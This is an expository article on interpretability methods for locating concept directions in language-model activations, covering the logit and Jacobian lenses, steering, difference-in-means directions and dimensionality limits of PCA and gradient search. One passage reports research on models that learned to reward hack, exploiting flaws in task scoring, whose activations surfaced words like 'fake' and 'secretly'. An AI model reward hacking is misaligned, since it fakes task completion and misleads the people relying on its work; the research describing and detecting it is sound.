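# Finding a Feature Direction in a Language Model When No Single Token Names the Concept

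## The residual stream, feature directions and anchor tokens

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and much of the field's work is finding out what those numbers represent. Researchers often look for a *feature direction*, a direction in activation space along which activations vary with the presence of one concept, such as a sport, a language or a refusal to help. They can use this direction to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model runs, and can add or remove it to see how the output changes. A feature direction is comparatively easy to find when a single token in the model's vocabulary names the concept. Many concepts have no such token, so finding their directions requires other methods and other evidence.

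### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which come from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A common word usually has its own token, but the tokenizer splits a rarer word into several, and different tokenizers may split it in different places.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and keep one vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, this vector holds little more than the current token's identity. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the *unembedding* turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and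 these scores determine the next token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms what is at each position. Both add their output to the stream. With h for the residual-stream vector and ℓ for the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out normalisation, as

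h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at any layer is therefore a sum: the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers have added since.

The length of the list is the number of dimensions, d. It is 5,376 in Gemma3-27B, the model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The worked examples from here on use d = 4,096, a common width for models with around eight billion parameters. The individual entries need not mean anything. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. Barez and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no such operation, so its axes could be rotated without changing the computation. A concept may lie along any direction, so nobody can find it by checking the 4,096 entries one by one.

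### Why directions, and how they share the space

By *concept*, Barez and colleagues mean a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" qualify, and so does a unit for which people have no word. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents a concept by a direction: the more strongly a text expresses the concept, the larger the multiple of one particular vector in the activation. In the strong version, every activation is approximately a weighted sum,

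h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is its strength in the current text. In the weak version only some concepts behave like this.

The idea that models represent features linearly goes back to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "men" and "women". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists this alongside more recent evidence that the log-odds of a model's output being in French are a linear function of its representation of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes an architectural argument from earlier work. A typical layer starts with a linear function, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

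Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a "useful approximation". They count successful probes and successful steering as support for the weak version, but they also cite cases where models use nonlinear or distributed representations. A failed search may therefore mean that the method missed the direction or that there is no single direction to find.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. In the proposed explanation, called *superposition*, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

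A flat sheet of paper has only two dimensions, but it can hold three concepts, such as cats, rain and France. If each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the centre and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, the cosine between any two is −0.5. The activation for a text about cats only is the cat arrow. Measuring it along the three arrows gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for rain and for France, so a cut-off at zero gets all three right. For a text about cats and rain, the activation is the sum of those two arrows. Cats and rain now measure 0.5 each and France −1, so the cut-off still works, although the signal for cats and rain is weaker. For a text about all three, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so none of the concepts can be detected. The arrangement therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once.

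The same trade-off is much more favourable in high dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read m features linearly when at most k of them are active at once, and that this number cannot be made much smaller. The number of features can therefore be exponentially large in d, but only a modest number can be active at once. It is less certain that large language models do this than the frequent use of the word "superposition" suggests. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even when there is no shortage of space.

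### Reading and writing

Let v be a feature direction, scaled to length 1. To *read* it, one computes the projection of the activation on it,

v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d,

or divides that number by the length of h to get the cosine, which does not depend on how long the activation happens to be. An activation of length 50 with a projection of 5 has a cosine of 0.1. A *probe* is a reading of this kind, or a linear classifier that researchers have trained on labelled activations.

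To *write* it, one adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h ← h + αv.

This is *steering*. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it, and subtracting (v·h)v removes whatever component was there.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a typical method. For each of 500 concept words, the experimenters gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words and used the difference as the concept's vector. In most experiments they added four times this vector (α = 4) at layer 37. The vectors had an average length of 4,664, so the added vector had an average length of roughly 18,700. A steering strength such as α = 4 can't be interpreted without the vector's length. The cosines between pairs of these vectors averaged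 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.281, so many pairs were not close to perpendicular despite the near-zero average.

The best vector for reading a concept may not be the best one for writing it. Suppose a model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), using two concepts from an example by Garg and colleagues. These vectors have a cosine of 0.6, so reading "cat" along (1, 0) gives 0.6 on a text that is happy and has no cat in it. Reading along (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "happy". That vector is a perfect probe here but a poor steering vector, because adding it to an activation raises "cat" by about 1.56 and also lowers "happy" by about 0.94.

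Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Here, "feature direction" means the vector that the model writes, which is (1, 0) in the example.

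### When a single direction is the wrong object

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) observes that the linear representation hypothesis has historically combined the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line with the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important part of "linear" is that features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. A feature can do both and still occupy several dimensions.

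Days of the week are the standard case. Yao and colleagues cite work in which models represent the days on a circle in a plane. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, so Monday and Wednesday both have a value of 0.62 along the Tuesday direction. That direction is good enough to detect Tuesdays, but no single direction represents "day of the week".

A linear probe can predict a concept well even when the model represents it in more than one dimension. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Changing the activation inside those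 six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. For concepts with many values, *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* proposes searching for a subspace, optionally shifted away from the origin, and steering with points sampled from it. Anyone looking for a direction should at least ask first whether the concept varies by degree or is one of many alternatives.

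### The anchor token and three harder cases

Soccer is an easy concept to find because a single token names it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. They read the residual stream with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that assigns a direction to every vocabulary token at every layer. At the colon just before the answer, *Soccer* stood out among the tokens, and the model then answered "Soccer". When they ran the model again and replaced the activation's component along the *Soccer* direction with an equal amount of the *Rugby* direction, the model answered "Rugby".

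All of this requires a token for soccer. In this report, an *anchor token* is a single vocabulary token that names the target concept or reliably marks it. This is not an established term. Without an anchor token, how hard it is to find the direction depends on what else there is to start from.

Sometimes a concept has a name, but the name takes several tokens. "Blackmail", for example, has no J-lens direction in the models that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues examined. On a transcript mainly about blackmail, the lens showed the fragments *black* and *ext*, the second presumably from "extortion", and a human reader had to complete them. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) report the same problem with "black hole" in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The J-lens showed only *black*, which is also a token in "black coffee". Averaging the directions of the tokens does not solve the problem,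 because "black hole" and "hole black" have the same average.

Other concepts, such as "appearing to meet a goal without meeting it", can be described but have no settled short name. "Cheating", "gaming" and "faking" each cover part of this concept, but also other things. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found words close to it when they applied the J-lens to models that had learned to reward hack, that is, to exploit flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. When these models were given an ordinary request for code to check credit-card numbers, *fake*, *secretly*, *fraud*, *trick* and *hidden* appeared near the top of the J-lens list, where a comparison model had *code* and *request*. These words are related to the concept, but none of them names it, and a direction taken from *fraud* alone would presumably also respond to bank fraud.

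An example in Gong and colleagues makes it plausible that models represent things of this kind. They gave a model two nearly identical puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but on the faulty puzzle its activations matched the phrase "contradiction between the statements". That phrase came from a list of candidates that the method had generated, so the match shows that the phrase fitted well, but not that its wording is exact.

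The hardest case is a concept that nobody has thought to look for, with no name or description, so that the model is the only starting point. Nobody knows how many such concepts there are, but Olah gives a reason in *Circuits Updates* to think there are many. Anthropic had extracted 13 million features from a Claude model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions from activations. They included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. The model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Since each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, Olah estimated that the true number of features was at least a hundred times higher.

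The available methods also depend on what a researcher has to start from. A name can go straight into a prompt. A description is useful only after someone has collected or written texts that fit it and texts that do not. A researcher who has only the model has to search the activations for structure, or test how different directions affect the output, and then work out what the result means.

### What a search has to deliver

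The task is to take a concept, or only a model, and return a direction, the layer where it applies, and evidence that the direction is the right one.

A complete answer includes the layer as well as the direction, because the residual stream changes from layer to layer and the best layer for reading a feature may differ from the best layer for steering with it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes were most accurate at layer 27 and steering was strongest at layer 20.

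Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the presence of the concept and to influence the associated behaviour. A direction that only predicts the concept may be tracking something that occurs alongside it in the test texts, and one that only influences the behaviour may do so through something other than the concept. A direction that meets both requirements may still not be the only one that represents the concept. For example, a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

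## What an anchor token supplies and what is lost without it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a token for "spider", so a researcher can start looking for the model's spider direction without collecting any texts. The token's row in the unembedding matrix is a candidate direction. The researcher can compare activations with that direction at every position and layer to find where to read the concept. The model can also output the token, or an answer that depends on it, so the researcher can use the output probabilities to score every attempt to strengthen, remove or replace the concept.

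### From a row of the unembedding to a direction

Let u_w be the row of the unembedding W_U that belongs to token w. At the last layer, the model computes the token's score, or *logit*, as

score(w) = u_w · norm(h_final),

where norm rescales the vector to a standard length and multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities. The rescaling divides every score by the same number, so it leaves the ranking alone. Apart from the learned constants, u_w is therefore the direction along which the final activation has to grow for token w to become more likely.

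The *logit lens* applies the same calculation to an earlier layer, as softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)). This is partly justified because the final vector equals h_ℓ plus what later layers add, so u_w · h_ℓ is, normalisation aside, what h_ℓ contributes directly to the token's score. But the calculation leaves out what later layers compute from h_ℓ. If a concept lies along one direction halfway through the model and later layers move it to another, the logit lens measures h_ℓ along the wrong direction.

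The J-lens estimates this change of direction. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final-layer vectors at t and at every later position. For small changes the shift is approximately linear, and a d × d matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian*, describes it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

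On a single prompt, the Jacobian would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with the concept. Averaging keeps the general part. With d = 4,096, J_ℓ has about 16.8 million entries at each layer. The readout then puts this one matrix in place of all the later layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Since u_w · (J_ℓ h_ℓ) equals (J_ℓᵀ u_w) · h_ℓ, the direction for token w at layer ℓ is J_ℓᵀ u_w, one row of W_U J_ℓ. Gong and colleagues also include the learned constants of the final normalisation as a diagonal matrix Γ, so their direction is J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w.

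A two-dimensional example shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose the unembedding row for "cat" is (1, 0) and the later layers turn an activation (a, b) into (a + 2b, b). The logit lens gives the activation (0, 1) a score of 0 for "cat". The J-lens gives it a score of 2, because the later layers turn it into (2, 1). The J-lens direction for "cat" at this layer is (1, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the logit lens direction.

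How much this correction helps depends on the layer and probably on the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the concept more reliably on all six, but only slightly on two. Both lenses give mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and they agree closely in the last few layers. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers on one measure, and that refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed this. Trying both lenses makes sense when working with a small model.

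### Where to read, and how to keep score

"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, and neither does the answer, "8". But when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the J-lens at the intermediate layers, *spider* appeared there. They then exchanged spider for ant. With v_s and v_t for the directions of the two tokens and V for the matrix that has them as columns, they computed the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, swapped the two entries of c, and wrote the difference back:

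h ← h + V(c_swapped − c).

If an activation has coordinates of 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the swap subtracts 4v_s, adds 4v_t, and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6". The token for "spider" had supplied the direction and shown where to look, and the probability of "6" showed whether the swap had worked.

The lens can also separate steps that happen at different depths. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", *21* reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, *42* about eight percentage points later, and *49*, the answer, only in the final layers. Someone looking for the intermediate result 21 could use this to choose which layers to read.

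On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, replacing that step changed the top answer to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a harder test of whether one direction works for many purposes, the experimenters swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was already weak along its token direction. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that do not match the number tokens. In either case, even when a token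 names the concept, the token's direction can be the wrong place to intervene.

The score can come from a set of tokens instead of a single one. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly a model expresses each of 50 concepts by adding up the probabilities of a set of tokens, which for refusal might include "cannot" and "won't". They chose tokens that occurred only in texts written to express the concept. However, at steering strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. A good direction can therefore score badly because the context makes the concept's words unlikely.

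### When the tokenizer splits the name

All of this is harder with "blackmail", which the J-lens shows only as *black* and *ext*. Similarly, on a question that required the concept of photosynthesis, the closest token the lens produced was *phot*. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only "photo" cannot tell whether it belongs to "photoperiodism" (organisms' response to day length) or to some other word.

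The lens produces fragments because it measures which token an activation makes more likely, and a model about to write "blackmail" has to write "black" first. The next token depends on "black" already being in the text. The unembedding has no single row for the whole word, so there is no vector to multiply by J_ℓ.

The direction for a name's first token is a poor substitute for a direction for the whole name. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that swapping the directions for *tch* and *beeth*, the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, did not change the answer to "German". Across 126 questions that required an unstated intermediate answer of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single tokens and sharply worse as the names got longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not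 help.

The right position to read is also harder to find without an anchor token. Several concepts share a fragment such as *black*, so scanning a text for the position where that fragment ranks highest no longer identifies a single concept.

If the concept's name has two tokens, a weaker form of the score is still available, which is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. If "black" has a probability of 0.2, and "mail" has a probability of 0.1 after it, "blackmail" has a probability of 0.02. Computing this requires running the model again with "black" in the text, and most of the 0.2 is for words other than "blackmail". This product can't be computed for a concept that has a description but no settled name, such as appearing to meet a goal without meeting it, because the model could word the concept in many ways. One could still use a set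 of tokens, as Shafran and Geva do, but only after collecting texts from which to choose them.

### What a missing token says about the concept

A model can have a concept even when no token for it appears in the lens. The clearest example is past tense, although the word *past* has its own token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a probe for past tense from the difference between average activations on past-tense and other sentences, then removed the part that token directions could account for. A real past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while *past* stayed far down the J-lens list. When they instead told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, *past* rose in the list and the probe's reading hardly changed. The probe was tracking whether the sentence was in the past tense, and the lens was tracking whether the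 model had the word *past* available to use.

Whether a concept's token appears in the lens also depends on how the model has to use the information. The model kept to the past tense when asked to continue a past-tense passage, but *past* did not appear in the lens. When the model was instead asked when the events in the same passage took place, *past* ranked near the top of the list at several positions.

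*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the J-lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions and have similar effects in different contexts. The J-lens can therefore miss a feature that matters only briefly, or that works differently from one context to the next, even if the feature has a name.

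The token directions nevertheless seem to matter for which item the model names. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took concept vectors made with the "Tell me about" prompt and fitted each one with a sum of 16 J-lens directions, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In the experiment where the model thinks of an item and names it, they then swapped items using either this token part or the remainder, scaled to the same length. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the token part and 5% with the remainder, compared with 88% when they swapped the J-lens directions themselves. When they also kept the remainder from re-entering the token directions at later layers, the remainder's effect disappeared.

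The 6–7% is weak evidence by itself, since a search through a large set of directions always finds some that happen to fit. In 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 of 128,000 random directions would together account for about 6% of a random vector. The swaps are much better evidence, although scaling both parts equally favors the token part, which is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The swaps might also work just because directions chosen for their effect on words are bound to affect which word the model says. Questions with an unstated intermediate step partly address this objection, because the model never says the swapped word. Swapping the token part of a data-built vector changed the answer in 61% of 90 such questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the experimenters held the intermediate's token directions fixed.

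All of these tests needed concepts that have tokens, so they do not show how a model handles a concept without one. They do show that the model uses information outside the token directions. For passages in Spanish, swapping the *Spanish* direction for the *French* one changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it evidently relied on another representation of the language when writing.

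For names of several tokens, some evidence suggests that the gap comes from the lens rather than the model. The *template lens*, which derives a direction from texts that lead up to a word, read and swapped long names about as well as short ones. No comparable test exists for concepts without a name. The model might represent such a concept along a direction that works like a token's, or only in the part of its activations that influences behaviour but cannot be reported in its output. A search limited to directions that make the model output particular words would miss the latter.

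### Directions from token weights and directions from data

Without an anchor token, the usual substitute is a *difference-in-means* direction, which is the average activation on texts that express the concept minus the average on texts that do not. Two papers from 2026 compared this direction with the token's direction in cases where both are available, and found that they mostly do not coincide.

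*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case where a token direction works very well. Gemma 2-2B-it, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, always wraps JSON in code-fence marks. The experimenters subtracted the unembedding row for the fence from the row for an opening brace. Projecting activations onto this direction distinguished fenced from clean output, and adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence on all 32 test queries. None of 100 random directions had any effect. Yet a direction built from activations with and without fencing was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

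Their second case is a model's response to things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Here they built the following directions:

| Direction | How they built it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Data-built detector | Mean activation on questions about fake things minus the mean on real ones | Separated fake from real perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less |
| Token-built detector | Openers such as "Unfortunately" minus openers such as "The" and "Paris" | Separated them almost perfectly, and adding it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% |
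| Refusal direction | "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" | Separated them only moderately (AUROC about 0.7) |

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cosine between the two detectors was 0.11. Many different directions can evidently detect the same thing in the same activations, so perfect detection is weak evidence that a search has found *the* direction.

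The paper's other main claim needs more caution. The cosine between the token-built detector and the refusal direction was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Galeone and colleagues present this as a stable signature of the gap between detecting and acting. But the token lists for the two directions overlap. Both add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two lists. If the rows of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11, so the value may reflect the choice of tokens more than the models. The directions are still far from identical, and Galeone and colleagues warn that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

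The evidence for the proposed remedy, turning the token-built detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, is also weaker than it looks. On harder questions, steering with the turned detector raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. In the only comparison with the unturned detector, the model refused 18 of 20 questions about invented things with the turn and 17 without it.

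*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) offers a more general reason why the two kinds of direction differ. The rows of the unembedding vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. The paper scores each concept direction on this basis, with a positive score if it is concentrated where the rows vary most and a negative score if it is concentrated where they vary least. For 27 word-level concepts, such as male and female or verb and past tense, difference-in-means directions averaged −0.28 across 17 models. Directions made by subtracting the unembedding rows of the same kinds of word pairs averaged about +0.07 in the four models tested.

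The first of these figures should be compared with the score of a random direction, though, not with zero. A random direction also gets a negative score, because it spreads evenly over all dimensions while the variation of the rows is concentrated in a few. In the nine Qwen models for which the paper gives the figure, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21. Difference-in-means directions scored lower in all nine, by 0.13 on average, so the effect is real there but smaller than −0.28 suggests. By a second measure, two Llama models showed practically no difference from random directions, and in OLMoE the effect was reversed. Trained probes also provide little support, since they scored −0.185 on Qwen2.5-3B, where random directions score −0.175.

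The contrast with token-built directions is better supported. Pairs of random tokens scored about −0.10, so subtracting one row from another does not by itself explain the positive scores of the concept pairs. The most likely interpretation is that token rows emphasise the differences that decide the next word, while activations also carry the concept in places that affect the output less. Consistent with this, adding only the high-variance part of a concept vector to Gemma-2-2b raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not.

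Both papers used plain unembedding rows without the J-lens correction, but they mostly compared late layers, where the correction should matter less than it would halfway through the model. Acharya and colleagues studied only words and simple grammatical contrasts, so it is unknown whether the pattern extends to concepts like honesty. For someone who has only texts to work with, a low cosine between a data-built direction and a related token, such as *fraud* for reward hacking, is no reason to discard the direction, and a high cosine would not show that it is right.

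### Choosing the direction during training

One could also choose a concept's direction before training instead of searching for it afterwards. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) add a term to the training objective that pulls labelled examples of the concept towards a fixed axis. Another term keeps activations from bunching together, and unlabelled examples are otherwise free to settle anywhere. The "anchor" in their title is this axis, not a token, so the method could in principle work for a concept that has no name if someone can label examples of it.

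Their test model was a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, in this case colours, and then reconstructs it. The compressed representation had four or five dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the worked examples here, and the concept was red. According to the summary *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to place red on its axis, even with deliberately noisy labels. Removing the red component from the activations then damaged the reconstruction of red but not of perpendicular colours such as lime and purple. The error for each colour followed the square of its cosine with red almost exactly (R² = 0.99).

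Deleting the axis from the network's weights worked less well at first. It damaged cyan too, because nothing had stopped the network from using the same axis for other colours. The fit between predicted and actual errors fell to R² = 0.37, and recovered to 0.98 only after extra training terms pushed all examples off the axis early in training, before letting red back in. Keeping an axis clear could be much harder in a language model, which has to represent far more concepts. Nobody has yet tried the method on a transformer, and the paper leaves open where in the residual stream to apply it and whether the model could bypass the chosen axis through attention or residual connections. The method also doesn't help a researcher whose model is already trained.

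## How the number of dimensions affects the search

Suppose a researcher has a trained model but no anchor token and no texts sorted by whether they express the concept. The researcher could guess directions, look for a direction along which the activations vary unusually much, or start from a random direction and improve it in small steps. Simple mathematical models show how the difficulty of each method depends on the number of dimensions, d. These models assume that the background noise is equally strong in every direction, which is far from true of real activations, so some of the results need correcting.

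### Guessing

Let v be the feature direction and u a guess, both of length 1. If one rotates the coordinates so that v is the first axis, the cosine u·v is simply the first coordinate of u. The squares of the 4,096 coordinates of u add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each square averages 1/4,096. By this argument, which *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives for a space of 384 dimensions, the cosine has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

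1/√d = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

In two dimensions, one in three random directions is within 60 degrees of the target (a cosine of at least 0.5). In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all random directions are within two or three degrees of perpendicular to it.

Making more guesses helps very little. For small t, the chance that one guess has a cosine above t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). The best of N guesses therefore reaches about the value of t at which N·e^(−dt²/2) equals 1, which is

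best of N ≈ √(2 ln N / d).

This gives a cosine of 0.08 for a million guesses and 0.10 for a billion, though the formula slightly overestimates the cosine. Since N appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the cosine from 0.08 to 0.16 takes about 10²⁴ guesses. The chance that a single guess reaches a cosine of 0.5 is about 10⁻²⁵⁸.

A direction with a cosine of 0.10 to the concept's direction v is not much use either. If the concept shifts the activation by 5 along v and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a probe along v separates text with the concept from text without it almost perfectly. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.10 to v, the shift is only 0.5 and the AUROC falls to about 0.64. Picking the best of a billion guesses also requires a score, which is not available here.

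The same formula shows how much a weak hint helps the search. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors for invented things, which had a cosine of only 0.11 in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. If all directions were equally likely, it would take about a million random guesses to find one that close to either detector.

### Looking for extra variance

If a concept is present in some texts and absent from others, the activations vary more along its direction than they otherwise would. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) looks for this extra variance by computing the covariance matrix of n activations and returning perpendicular directions in order of the variance along them. The directions are the matrix's eigenvectors and the variances are its eigenvalues.

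With limited data, PCA also finds directions of high variance in pure noise. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance for n samples in d dimensions spread out between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With twice as many samples as dimensions, they range from 0.09 to 2.91. PCA can reveal a concept only if the variance along its direction stands out from this spread.

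The *spiked-covariance model* describes the situation. All directions have a variance of 1 except for a few "spikes", and the variance along a spike is 1 + θ. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved for complex-valued Gaussian data that a spike separates from the noise only if

θ > √(d/n).

Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved that the same threshold holds for real-valued data, Gaussian or not. In one simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the threshold for θ was 0.71. Two spikes with true variances of 3 and 4 appeared as eigenvalues of 3.78 and 4.59, close to the predicted 3.75 and 4.67.

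The change at the threshold is abrupt. *Data Field Theory* (2026) explains in a short review that below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays among the noise eigenvalues. The first principal component is then practically no better than a random guess.

For a rare concept, the threshold is demanding. Suppose that the noise has a variance of 1, and that the concept is present in 1 token in 1,000 and shifts the activation by 5. That is a large shift, easy to detect if one knows the direction. But the variance it adds is only

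θ ≈ 0.001 × 5² = 0.025,

so n has to exceed d/θ² = 4,096/0.000625, or about 6.6 million tokens. About 6,600 of these contain the concept, and a few hundred of them would be enough if they carried labels.

In general, a concept with frequency p and shift a needs more than about d/(p²a⁴) tokens. The number grows only in proportion to d, so doubling the width of the model doubles it. Rarity and weakness cost far more:

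| Frequency of the concept | Shift | Tokens needed at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 6.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 105 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 655 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 66 billion |

These numbers are only enough to reach the threshold, where the first component begins to tilt towards v. In the first case, a standard formula for the same model gives a cosine of 0.5 after about 9 million tokens and 0.9 after about 35 million. The model also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so real searches probably need more tokens.

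*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that, in this idealised setting, every fixed spike exceeds the threshold once the number of tokens n is large enough compared with the number of dimensions d. For noise of variance σ², the paper gives the threshold as σ²√(d/n), so doubling the noise's standard deviation multiplies the number of tokens needed by 16.

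### Following a gradient from a random start

An alternative to computing a covariance matrix is to choose a loss, start from a random direction, and repeatedly adjust the direction slightly to reduce the loss. The first steps are difficult because the loss is nearly flat around a random direction.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses the simplest version of this search. Each step uses one new sample, moves the estimate slightly, and rescales it to length 1. Averaged over samples, the loss depends only on the cosine m between the estimate and the target. A random start in d dimensions has a cosine of about 1/√d, so early progress depends on how steep the loss is near m = 0.

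Their *information exponent*, k, measures this. It is the order of the first derivative of the average loss that is not zero at m = 0. If the loss starts out like −m, then k = 1. If it starts out like −m², then k = 2, and so on. Near zero, the slope is proportional to m^(k−1), so without noise the cosine grows as

m_new ≈ m + (constant) · m^(k−1).

With k = 1, the search has a slope to follow from the start. With k = 2, the cosine grows in proportion to its current size, and it doubles five times to go from 1/64 to 1/2. With k = 3, the starting slope is only 1/4,096.

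The next table applies the definition to the rare-concept example. The sample counts leave out constants, and for k of 2 or more, the proof that this many samples are enough requires extra logarithmic factors.

| k | Example of what to maximise | Slope at m = 1/64, relative to k = 1 | Order of samples at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement with labels | 1 | d ≈ 4,100 |
| 2 | Variance along the direction | 1/64 | d ln d ≈ 34,000 |
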